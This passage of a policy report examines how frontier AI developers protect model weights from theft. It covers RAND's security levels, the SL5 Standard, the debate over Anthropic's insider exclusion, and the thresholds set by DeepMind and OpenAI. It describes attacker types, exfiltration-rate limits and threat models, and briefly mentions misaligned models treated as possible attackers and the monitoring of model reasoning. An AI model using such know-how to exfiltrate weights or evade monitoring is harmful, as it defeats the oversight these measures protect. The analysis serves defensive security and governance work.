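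How much time the attacker has also affects the design. Some controls limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so that copying a whole model would take too long even if nobody noticed. In an invented example, copying two terabytes of weights at a limit of one gigabyte a day would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. At ten gigabytes a day it would take 200 days, which is well within the time an OC5 operation has. Under the standard, each company sets its own limit.

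This control works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. It does much less to protect the wider list of assets. Thiergart said in her talk that an algorithmic secret can be a couple of lines of code, and no practical limit on volume would stop that from leaving.

### Where a company may need its government

Vetting is the first of the draft's open questions. The standard sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, with deeper checks at each level. The authors call this the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearance, but doubt that it is enough against an OC5 attacker. A company might also need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers.

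Access to some equipment is also restricted. Only companies that contract for the government can use a US programme for trusted chip factories or get encryption devices that the NSA certifies to a higher standard than the draft requires. Inspection is another gap, because under the draft a company's own security chief certifies its buildings. The authors ask whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. This may be the most important gap for outsiders, because without government accreditation they would depend largely on the company's word that its buildings meet SL5.

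Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also concluded that some measures for protecting algorithmic insights from highly capable states might require government support and years of preparation. But existing government methods may not suit AI companies. Thiergart said that US security clearance takes too long, that many of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens, and that separating information as strictly as is usual would reduce productivity too much. She also doubted that leading engineers would move to a remote site to work beside a data centre. She proposed reusing government methods where the companies could adapt them and inventing new ones elsewhere.

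Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the U.S. government must treat the security of leading AI developers as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to private business.

### Whether any defence could hold

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible for models connected to the internet. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* reports that some experts think today's commercial products and best practices cannot defend any internet-connected system against states. The SL5 Standard avoids this problem by removing the internet connection.

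Isolating the network would prevent customers from using a model inside it. Thiergart asked in her talk whether a company at SL5 could keep running models for users. The company could run a second copy elsewhere for customers, but a thief needs only one copy, so the weights would be no safer than the less protected copy. The standard therefore suits a company that keeps its strongest model for its own research, and would be much harder to adopt for one that depends on selling access to that model.

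Nevo agrees in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility or plan is adequate for making full use of the most advanced models while defending them from the most capable states. He proposes a national programme over two to three years (printed as "23 years", without the dash), led from the White House and covering software, hardware, personnel, facilities and security operations. It would begin with a feasibility study, followed by small pilot sites that could run finished models but not train them from scratch. In an emergency, these sites could also protect models that turned out to be critical only after training. The last stage would be full-scale data centres that the government owns and runs in partnership with companies, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

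Nevo argues that companies would not do this by themselves because they bear only part of the harm from a theft or a hidden flaw, and because a company that spends heavily on security when others do not may fall behind its competitors. Like the task force, he wants the tools to be ready without requiring companies to use them immediately. He also wants the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA to test important systems every quarter, because commercial testers cannot reproduce the methods of the most advanced states. Any claim to SL5 is hard to test privately, since a private red team can imitate a criminal group fairly well but not an attacker whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge.

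Companies would have a long way to go to reach SL5. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair reason to doubt the exact rating, but Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, also told the newspaper that neither had fully reached SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. If both estimates are roughly right, these two companies moved up by less than one level in eighteen months.

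Some of the remaining problems are open research questions. Thiergart and her co-authors write that the best available methods for detecting malicious content in data are not good enough to stop sophisticated attackers, and that breakthroughs will be needed. They are also unsure whether suitable chips will be available in time, and whether encryption can protect long-distance links between sites from a state. The question about encryption became more pressing in December 2026. Faisal reports that the NSA warned that month that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems.

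### The sceptics and the meaning of "state-proof"

Comments on *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do*, a LessWrong forum post that predates the standard, express stronger doubts about SL5. One commenter argued that developers would need "state proof" security once AI made AI research ten times faster. Another, who had previously worked in formal security, replied that no such thing existed.

The sceptic had a technical objection and a practical one. The technical objection was that nobody could reasonably expect to protect a file in use from such an attacker for two years. A company can lock away an encrypted backup, but a chip must process the weights unencrypted, and the standard gives this as a reason attackers would target the chips. The sceptic also thought that RAND's list omitted many standard espionage techniques, but did not show that any particular combination of defences would fail.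 History gives the technical objection some support. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk on the same problem, uses the F-35 fighter as its first example of what happens when a motivated state wants information that a government or company has every incentive to protect. Such cases show that states often succeed, which is a good reason to doubt a confident claim of safety, but they do not settle what a purpose-built facility could achieve.

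The practical objection was that companies would never accept the isolation and supply-chain requirements. In the sceptic's experience, organisations that refused a necessary measure usually adopted an inadequate substitute and pretended it was equivalent. Security staff from leading companies have since helped to develop a standard with these requirements, and Lisa Thiergart's profile on the website of MATS, a research training programme, says that her team is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with such companies. This is some evidence against the objection, but a prototype costs far less than moving a company's main work behind an isolated network. Self-certification would also make it easier for companies to claim that an inadequate substitute meets the standard.

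The sceptic preferred to reduce the harm from a theft, but expected companies to resist this too, because they would have to accept that their defences would probably fail.

When pressed to define "state-proof", the first commenter said that even a top-priority Chinese effort, such as one of the top three, would be 80 to 90 per cent likely to fail to steal the weights within two years. The two had been arguing about different attackers. The sceptic took "top three" to mean the priorities of the whole Chinese state, alongside its own survival. The commenter had meant the three most prioritised cyberattacks of the year, and quoted RAND's definition of OC5 to make this clear. The sceptic conceded that this was a weaker attacker, but still thought two years of protection unrealistic.

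This definition adds information that the category label omits. OC5 describes how strong the attacker is, but not how long the defence must hold or how likely it should be to do so. Neither RAND's "most" nor the standard's "plausibly" gives a number.

A numerical probability also lets readers calculate the remaining risk. If the risk is steady over time, a defence with an 80 to 90 per cent chance of holding for two years carries a 5 to 11 per cent risk of theft each year, and a 27 to 49 per cent risk over six years. A state that makes one such effort against each of three equally protected developers over two years has the same 27 to 49 per cent chance of stealing at least one developer's weights, if the outcomes are independent, because the chance that all three defences hold is 0.8³ to 0.9³. A state that would accept any leading model therefore has a much better chance of success than the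 10 to 20 per cent it has against a single developer.

The 80 to 90 per cent figure is the level of confidence a developer should have. Too few OC5 operations become public to check it against past attacks, so the developer would have to justify that confidence by other means. The definition covers only theft of the weights, so a company using the standard would need separate figures for sabotage and for stolen research.

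The commenter added that developers might soon need to withstand an attack of unprecedented size, beyond OC5. RAND's definition of OC5 covers single operations with budgets of up to $1 billion. Nevo expects secure data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars, and a rival state that valued the models as highly might well spend more than $1 billion to steal them.

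## Anthropic's list of covered attackers and the dispute over who is an insider

RAND's categories describe an attacking operation by its people, money, time and existing resources. A developer can also specify its attackers by listing the groups its defences must stop and those they need not stop. Anthropic does this in its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard, which is part of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The policy is a public commitment to strengthen safeguards as models become more capable. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, contains the lists that people later argued over.

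A list is easy to read, because readers can understand "organized cybercrime groups" without working out what a $1 million operation looks like. But it gives only titles, not the definitions that RAND tells its readers to rely on. An attacker can also belong to two groups at once, one in scope and one out. In November 2025, a dispute over such an attacker depended on a single phrase.

### The groups in and out of scope

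The standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published the month the company first applied the standard, restates the scope in slightly different words.

| Attackers | Policy | Activation report |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists (hackers with a political cause), criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams | In scope | In scope |
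| State-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | In scope | In scope |
| Insiders | "Internal employees" in scope, except sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Basic insiders in scope; sophisticated or state-compromised insiders out of scope |
| State-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new methods of attack or through an insider | Out of scope | Out of scope, as "nation-state attackers" |
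| The strongest non-state groups | About ten out of scope | "Advanced persistent threat (APT)-level actors" out of scope |

The ten or so non-state groups have state-level resources or backing and can devise new attacks that use zero-days. "Advanced persistent threat" is an industry term for skilled, well-funded attackers who can stay in a target's systems for a long time. The activation report does not specify how many there are. Since Anthropic presents the report's list as a summary of the policy, the policy's narrower wording should probably take precedence. The standard does not name the ten or so groups, so outsiders cannot tell whether a particular gang is included.

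Anthropic excludes the attackers in the last two rows because further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. The exclusions therefore depend on what the thief could do with the model, whereas RAND's levels depend on how hard the thief is to stop. One capability threshold for ASL-3 is a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A state with its own weapons scientists gains less from such help. However, this reasoning covers only the thief's own use of the model, and a state could pass its copy on to the people the threshold concerns, or lose it to them.

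The reasoning also does not explain why some insiders are out of scope, since an employee who steals the weights may know no more about weapons than any other amateur. The exclusion comes from a footnote, which Anthropic widened in version 2.2. There Anthropic sorts insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights". A basic insider has neither persistent nor time-limited access, while a sophisticated insider has persistent access or can request time-limited access.

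"Sophisticated" therefore refers to an insider's access rather than their skill, so a technician who looks after the right machines is a sophisticated insider and a gifted hacker in another department is a basic one. The two definitions overlap slightly, because both fit an employee who could request temporary access but does not currently have it. A bigger problem is that the footnote does not define "insider" itself.

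Readers could equate ASL-3 with RAND's SL3 because the names are similar. SL3 covers insiders with access to sensitive resources. ASL-3 excludes those insiders if their access extends to the systems that process the weights, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

### What the controls are for

Anthropic activated the standard when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not determined that the model needed this much protection, but could not rule it out. Experts Anthropic consulted thought AI would mostly contribute to weapons by helping with long processes that require repeated interactions. Unlimited, unmonitored use of stolen weights is therefore much more dangerous than a few harmful answers.

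The company added more than 100 security controls and described the purposes of several:

- Limits on outgoing data should eventually make it very difficult to copy the weights before anyone notices, even for an attacker who has already broken deep into the company's systems. The limits in place in May 2025 were preliminary.
- A second person must approve any employee's request for access to the weights, so one stolen account is less likely to expose them.
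- Restrictions on which programs staff computers can run block less sophisticated malicious software.
- Extra review of changes to important code guards against tampering through suppliers.

The second of these controls applies to employees who can request temporary access to the weights, who count as sophisticated insiders under Anthropic's definition. Anthropic therefore has some defences against people who are out of scope, but it does not promise that those defences will hold and does not have to demonstrate that they would. When it announced the activation, Anthropic also committed to keep improving its protection against more sophisticated insiders.

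The activation report states that 5.2 per cent of employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent expected under the policy, but it does not estimate how likely the controls are to stop any group on the list. Neither "highly protected" nor RAND's "likely" specifies a probability.

Anthropic must also document how its models will meet the standard in a partner's computing environment, where the safeguards may differ. The report requires partners to adopt equivalent controls, including protection against insider threats. "Insider" here most naturally means someone inside the partner's organisation, but it is less clear whether that person also counts as an insider under Anthropic's scope list.

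### The case for a breach

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published a post there about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), titled *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. His premise was that model weights can be no more secure than the companies that host them. Amazon and Google offered Claude through their cloud services in many regions, and Microsoft had just announced that it would offer Claude too. Habryka inferred that copies of the weights were in many ordinary data centres belonging to these companies.

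Habryka then considered a corporate espionage team at one of the three companies, acting with the support of a senior executive. Corporate espionage teams are in scope, and the standard makes no exception for those at Anthropic's hosts. He considered two exclusions that might apply and rejected both. He rejected the exclusion for about ten powerful non-state groups because the team would have no state behind it and would not need new zero-day attacks. He added that if Amazon and Google counted as such groups, it would be hard to keep the total near ten. He rejected the exclusion for insiders because everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic.

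Habryka thought that such a team could extract the weights without much difficulty, because the machines would be in its own company's buildings. He concluded that Anthropic was probably in breach of its policy. He objected that the company's written commitment seemed incompatible with its conduct, though he did not consider this especially reckless and was unsure whether good security at Anthropic was good for the world. In a postscript, he suggested with much less confidence that hosting at Microsoft might also expose the weights to outside attackers.

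The conclusion holds only if this attacker is in scope and would probably succeed. Habryka cited the text of the policy as evidence that the attacker is in scope. To judge whether the attacker would succeed, he had to infer from public information how the hosts protected the weights, because neither Anthropic nor its partners had published the details.

### The replies from Anthropic

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extended ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed its models, including cloud services. He said Anthropic had made no exceptions for the hosts Habryka named, and he agreed that an exception would have been a violation. He could not discuss specific partnerships.

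Habryka asked whether Clinton was confident that none of the hosts could extract the weights, even with a senior executive's support, and agreed that, if so, Anthropic was complying with its policy. By Habryka's account, Clinton replied briefly that the May amendment, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern. Clinton's first defence, that the standard was applied everywhere, was a reason to think the attacker would fail. If the attacker is out of scope, however, Anthropic complies even if the attacker would succeed.

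Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, wrote that Habryka's scenario was out of scope because of the May amendment, however secure the cloud companies were. He thought "insider" naturally included people at partner organisations who had authorised access, and that a definition published by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, supported this reading.

Karnofsky also gave a reason, which the footnote does not. He argued that people with authorised access are hard to defend against for similar reasons, whoever employs them, and that extra protection against them brings limited benefit because a company already has selfish reasons to keep the group small and vet its members. At this level of model capability, he was mainly worried about individual terrorists and small groups, and he thought security that kept out most opportunistic attackers would contain that threat.

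Habryka answered that this reading had absurd consequences, since Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to a rival company's chief executive, with a request not to use them, and still comply with its policy. He had consulted between five and fifteen people, many with some background in computer security, as well as the AI models Claude and Gemini, and had found nobody outside Anthropic who considered Karnofsky's reading natural. This poll is weak evidence, because Habryka chose the people and framed the questions. The policy's text is better evidence for his view, because Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees", which suggests that the insiders the footnote classifies are employees.

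RAND's use of "insider" does not settle who counts as one. Another commenter searched *Securing AI Model Weights* for the word and found a passage that gives company employees as an example of insider threats, which implies that there are others. Almost everywhere else, RAND mentions only employees.

### Whether the attacker would try

Karnofsky doubted that cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would approve such a theft with AI at its current level. Habryka estimated about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three had a team capable of it, and around a 6 per cent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within the next year.

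Habryka defended the possibility on Twitter with a hypothetical calculation. He supposed that 30 per cent of a company's market value depends on having the best model, and that stealing a rival's weights makes having it ten percentage points more likely. The theft would then be worth about 3 per cent of the company's value on average. With a 10 per cent chance of getting caught, it would pay as long as getting caught cost less than 30 per cent of the company's value. His critic in the exchange, Max Hodak, replied that the theft would almost certainly be a felony and that executives would go to prison. The calculation leaves out the prospect of prison for the people who would have to order the theft.

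The dispute depends partly on whether the specification considers an attacker's willingness to attack. RAND's scores take willingness into account. Anthropic lists groups without that condition, and Habryka argued that Anthropic could not promise to withstand corporate espionage teams while silently omitting those with the best opportunity and an unusually strong motive. Karnofsky's doubts would be a good reason to exclude cloud companies openly, but they are a weaker reason to read the existing list as already excluding them, unless "highly protected" can include protection by deterrence.

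### Access to the systems or access to the weights

Habryka and Karnofsky then disagreed about how many people the exclusion covered. Habryka estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people met Karnofsky's definition of a sophisticated insider. He and the people he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he did not think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access to the weights, and that fewer outsiders than Anthropic staff would meet the definition.

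Habryka pointed out that the policy uses a different test. Its footnote refers to access to systems that process the weights, and far more people can reach a machine than have permission to handle what is on it. Karnofsky then wrote that he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights. He had asked around but was still not sure why the footnote was worded as it was. He now said that partner employees were in scope if they could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights.

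The table applies three readings to five people, each assumed to be secretly working for a corporate espionage team, which would normally be in scope. It also assumes that an exclusion overrides an inclusion, though the policy has no explicit rule on this.

| Person | Only Anthropic's staff are insiders; the test is access to systems | Partners' staff can be insiders; the test is access to systems | Partners' staff can be insiders; the test is authorised access to weights |
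|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researcher with authorised access to the weights | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Anthropic engineer who maintains the machines but may not handle the weights | Out of scope | Out of scope | In scope |
| Cloud company engineer with authorised access to the weights | In scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Cloud company technician who can reach the machines but may not handle the weights | In scope | Out of scope | In scope |
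| Cloud company salesperson with no access to the machines | In scope | In scope | In scope |

The first column gives Habryka's reading, the second gives Karnofsky's reading as Habryka first understood it, and the third gives what Karnofsky said he had meant. The technician is the important case because most people in a data centre are presumably more like the technician than the authorised engineer. The second row shows that the choice of test also affects Anthropic's own staff.

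Suppose, for illustration, that each excluded person independently has a one in 10,000 chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt that the standard does not cover is then about 0.7 per cent a year with 75 excluded people and about 22 per cent with 2,500. Technicians would be less likely to succeed than people with authorised access, so the difference in actual thefts would be smaller.

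A wide exclusion could also weaken protection against groups that are clearly in scope, because a criminal group may take over the account of someone who has the access it needs. One commenter doubted that Anthropic could be highly protected against organised cybercrime if the exclusion applied to a large share of its technical employees, since outside attackers typically use an insider's access.

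Habryka's reading also has a gap. If only Anthropic's staff can be insiders, no group on either list clearly includes a cloud technician who steals the weights alone for money, since the technician is neither an internal employee nor part of an espionage team. Yet such a technician may be a more likely thief than a team with an executive's backing.

### What the exchange left open

Karnofsky's clarification narrowed the exclusion, but it also undermined the claim that the May amendment had answered Habryka. If technicians and managers without authorised access are in scope, Anthropic has to be highly protected against them, and the two men disagreed about whether it was. Karnofsky's impression was that Anthropic met this requirement, but he said that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know all the details of how the company had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka still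 thought it unlikely that Anthropic met the requirement.

Commenters disagreed about whether someone with physical access to a machine can obtain the data on it, and none of them had public evidence about the particular machines that hold Claude's weights. An independent audit could provide such evidence. The policy commits Anthropic to plan for audits, including tests by expert red teams, but does not require it to share the findings with anyone except management. Outsiders therefore have only Habryka's inference and the word of Anthropic's staff, which are not enough to establish either a breach or compliance. The case that the footnote was badly worded is much stronger, because Karnofsky himself had understood it to mean something other than what it said.

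Nobody disclosed who at the partner companies has authorised access. Habryka thought the exclusion might still apply to hundreds of people, or perhaps only tens, with opportunity and motive, and he was particularly concerned about top executives. Karnofsky did not say whether the exclusion applied to them, but he noted that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an excluded person as a security incident.

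Habryka proposed three corrections, in order of preference: an explicit exclusion for major cloud providers, a different word for the people Anthropic meant to exclude, or at least a clear definition of "insider". Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision in the next version. He also took the dispute as a sign that the policy was too detailed, because a company cannot be confident in advance which measures will reduce risk most. A less detailed policy would have avoided this dispute, but it would also have made the commitment harder to check. Habryka could test the policy against a particular attacker only because it named corporate espionage teams.

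Version 3.0 followed in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls it the policy's most significant update yet. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Whether that includes the chief executive of a cloud company depends on whose staff count as insiders.

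## Matching the attacker to the model's capability in company policies and law

Anthropic's ASL-3 lists cover only one level of protection, but a developer whose models keep improving also has to decide when to prepare for stronger attackers. Under most published policies, the more harm a model could help someone do, the stronger the attackers its developer should be able to keep from the weights.

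To apply the rule, a developer defines capability thresholds in advance, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and attaches safeguards to each one. It then tests its new models and applies the matching safeguards if a model reaches a threshold or the tests cannot rule that out. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve developers' policies on elements that include capability thresholds and the security of model weights.

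The rule has two justifications. A more capable model can do more harm if stolen, and it attracts better-equipped thieves. Anthropic's exclusion of some states from ASL-3 showed that these justifications can imply different attackers, because the amateurs who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are the least able to steal it. Developers therefore have to decide whether to prepare for the people who would benefit most from the weights or for those most able to steal them.

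### How the attacker grows in Anthropic's policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and the company's policy page still listed it as current when updated on 2 December. Earlier versions listed required controls for each level, but Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid for future models. Instead, it describes the safety argument a developer should be able to make, including which attackers the argument should address.

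The first threshold is close to the ASL-3 threshold for weapons but covers only chemical and biological weapons. The developer should be able to argue strongly that neither using its products nor stealing the weights will make individuals and relatively small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require precautions against opportunistic theft, such as central control over software updates and third-party applications.

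The second threshold concerns novel weapons that could cause as much harm as COVID-19 or more. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programmes. At this threshold, the developer's security should hold against "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors", which Anthropic thinks would probably require security roughly in line with RAND's SL4.

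RAND's budget limits help explain the jump to SL4. A programme with several million dollars exceeds the limit for OC3, so a cautious defender would prepare for OC4. The comparison is imperfect because the programme would spend most of its money on biology, but it could still hire hackers or buy the weights from someone who had already stolen them.

The third step applies to models that can automate research in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security. Anthropic currently tests only for automated AI research. It would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if automation plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress and seemed likely to accelerate it further. This threshold requires considering the widest range of attackers because faster AI research could bring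 about all the other dangers very quickly. The developer's argument should cover every user and team, "including those backed by top-tier states". It should also cover malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff.

The provision about the chief executive covers more than theft. Companies often have internal tools with fewer restrictions than their products, and an executive could misuse one without copying any weights. An insider might also modify a model without permission. Anthropic therefore recommends an internal usage policy, backed by monitoring and limits on what any one person can do.

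Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 at both the second and third steps, although the attackers are stronger at the third. A model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for the top-priority state operations that SL5 is meant to stop, as the SL5 Standard assumes. SL4 therefore looks too low for the attackers that Anthropic describes, unless "roughly in line" can mean considerably more security than SL4. Anthropic also plans "moonshot" research into unprecedented security against the world's best-resourced attackers, which suggests that it does not consider existing methods sufficient.

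A further threshold, for misaligned models in high-stakes settings, treats the model itself as the possible attacker.

### Why SL4 is not a commitment

For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the industry. At the first threshold the two are nearly the same, since Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will continuously meet the recommendation. At the second, it recommends roughly SL4 to the industry but promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more uses of its models. The attackers ASL-3 covers do not include states that specifically target Anthropic or insiders with access to the systems that process the weights, and an OC4 operation could involve either.

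Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem: the overall risk depends on every leading developer. If a careful company paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the companies with the weakest protection would set the pace of development, and the careful one might lose its ability to do safety research. The argument applies quite directly to theft. If three companies have equally capable models and only one reaches SL4, a state that wants such a model can steal it from one of the other two. The secure company has then accepted the cost and slower work but done little to reduce the danger.

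That reasoning is much weaker when one company has a clear lead, because a thief cannot get an equivalent model elsewhere. For this case, Anthropic commits to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument, along the lines of its recommendations, that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment applies if Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. Anthropic also commits to match or exceed its competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay its work until it can, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument.

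SL4 could therefore become close to a commitment in either situation, but Anthropic judges whether the situation has arisen and expects that it will often lack the information to tell. Standards can also fall together when several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* observes. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, are a partial check. In each, it has to discuss whether its models have crossed the thresholds and, where relevant, whether it meets the recommended standard. A shortfall from SL4 should therefore become public, although Anthropic may redact details.

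Anthropic also says the level of security should depend on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible, industry-wide safety regime. Companies within such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. This is probably because a rival subject to the same rules would have to apply equivalent safeguards to a stolen model, so the theft would harm the victim's business without greatly increasing the risk of catastrophe.

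This makes sense given the policy's narrow concern with catastrophic risk, but a company that broke the law to get a model might also break the safety rules that apply to it. The regime would be credible only if inspectors could detect both the theft and the safety violations. The discount could also exclude the corporate espionage team that Habryka described in the previous section, if its employer belonged to the regime. For now the discount should make little difference, because no regime of this kind covers all the leading developers.

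### Google DeepMind's levels and its reasons for them

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on RAND's levels more directly, recommending one for each "critical capability level", its term for a threshold at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without further safeguards. The latest version listed on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page is 3.1, from 17 April 2026.

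The three misuse thresholds cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind assigns all three "Security Level 2+", a level it created for them. It builds on RAND's SL2 by adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, such as background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams, and tests that imitate advanced hacking groups. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis of the update, calls the new level an improvement but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

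SL2+ is difficult to place on RAND's scale. Its additional measures target roughly the attackers in OC3, which SL3 should stop. But Google DeepMind ranks SL2+ below SL3 and does not specify how often it should stop those attackers. It may be best to read SL2+ as SL2 with some preparation for OC3. The company also uses RAND's levels as goals without adopting RAND's lists of measures for each level.

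Google DeepMind gives a different reason for SL2+ in each of the three domains. For weapons, it accepts that a theft could be highly damaging because defences against some of these weapons are hard to build. But it argues that the people who would gain most from the weights have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be as good at stealing them as an OC3 group.

Like Anthropic's reason for excluding states from ASL-3, this depends on a stolen copy staying with the thief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that amateurs have a 1 per cent chance of stealing the weights and would cause 100 units of harm with them, while a state has a 50 per cent chance but would cause only one unit of extra harm. The amateurs are the greater concern, with an expected harm of 1 unit against the state's 0.5. But if the state's copy also has a 10 per cent chance of leaking to amateurs, that adds 5 units (0.5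 × 0.1 × 100) and makes the state by far the more important attacker to stop. The framework includes no estimate of how likely such a leak is.

For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind acknowledges that well-resourced states might want the model. It still recommends SL2+ because defenders could respond to a theft by automating their own security, and society could adapt in other ways. It concludes that higher security is probably not worth the harm to innovation. It reasons similarly about manipulation, where the harm would develop more slowly and social defences could limit it. It describes the manipulation threshold as exploratory.

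Google DeepMind recommends stronger protection, SL3, for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates, because a thief could use it to develop still more powerful models and the effects could last a long time. It stops at SL3 because it expects the acceleration to come from models combined with a company's tools and working methods, so a thief who took only the weights would miss part of the benefit.

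SL4 applies once a model can fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI capabilities, at a roughly comparable cost. Someone with enough computing power could then use the stolen model to quickly develop much more capable ones. Google DeepMind thinks this could be catastrophic if nobody had an effective defence against rapidly improving AI, and accepts that the necessary security may slow innovation substantially.

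The difference between cyber and research therefore depends mainly on what defenders could do after a theft. Defenders can fix software flaws, and may use similar models to find them before attackers do. But a thief who can automate AI research could produce new dangers faster than anyone can prepare for them. The argument is weakest in assuming that defenders will adapt in time. A company with good engineers may patch its systems in days, while a hospital or water utility may take much longer. If a stolen model could do severe damage in that interval, the case for protecting it only at SL2+ would be weak.

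Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind presents its upper levels as tasks for the whole industry. It considers its recommendations the minimum for every developer whose model reaches a threshold, and it thinks they will do little good unless all of those developers comply. Google DeepMind may still accept a lower level for itself if its security matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It therefore recommends SL4 for automated research but does not strictly require it.

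### OpenAI's list of measures

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It requires security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard when a model reaches the High threshold in any of these three categories. A model reaches that threshold for self-improvement when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

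OpenAI's High standard consists of several layers of defence, access limited to what each job needs, secure software development and suppliers, monitoring, and independent audits. It does not specify which attackers these measures should stop. In RAND's terms, this is a benchmark with no stated outcome, whereas Google DeepMind adopts only the outcomes. An auditor could use the standard to check whether OpenAI has put the measures in place, but not whether they are good enough, because defences that stop a criminal gang may not stop a state.

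Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework has no security standard for Critical, but OpenAI committed to halt further development of a model that reached this threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described work to secure its research environments and expand its monitoring of models' written reasoning. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework and that the new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 per cent.

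OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that its tests supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both that model and GPT-6 Astra. Version 2 therefore calls for more than High security for both models' weights, but it doesn't specify how much more or against which attackers.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline requirements of frontier AI laws, including those in California and the European Union. It is separate from the better-known Preparedness Framework, though the two partly overlap. Anyone checking OpenAI's obligations has to consult both, because the Preparedness Framework may not be the document that governs a legal question.

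### What other developers disclose

Zhang's survey is the fullest comparison of attackers across company policies. It collects every description of a threat actor that twelve developers had given, as of 21 April 2026, when discussing cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The actors described are mostly people who might misuse a model, so the survey is only indirect evidence about people who might steal a model's weights.

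The descriptions vary greatly. Magic, which develops coding models, described a malicious actor with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. Amazon referred to a "moderately skilled actor" with an undergraduate-level understanding of cyberattacks. Other companies used terms such as "well-resourced" without defining them. Zhang found no description in the policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia.

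Magic's example shows why descriptions of misusers do not transfer easily to weight security, and why a policy can describe misusers in detail without specifying who might steal the weights. The imagined student has as much money as RAND's ten-person syndicate but far less skill and far fewer people, and Magic intends the money to pay for running a model, not stealing one.

Zhang also points out that most of the detailed descriptions come from companies that keep their weights private. Major developers of open models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely not published any. Theft stops being a concern once a developer publishes the weights, but until then the developer needs to protect them, since a thief could release them before the developer has decided whether to.

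The table compares the policies. Where a developer uses a RAND level without describing the attacker, the entry gives RAND's own definition.

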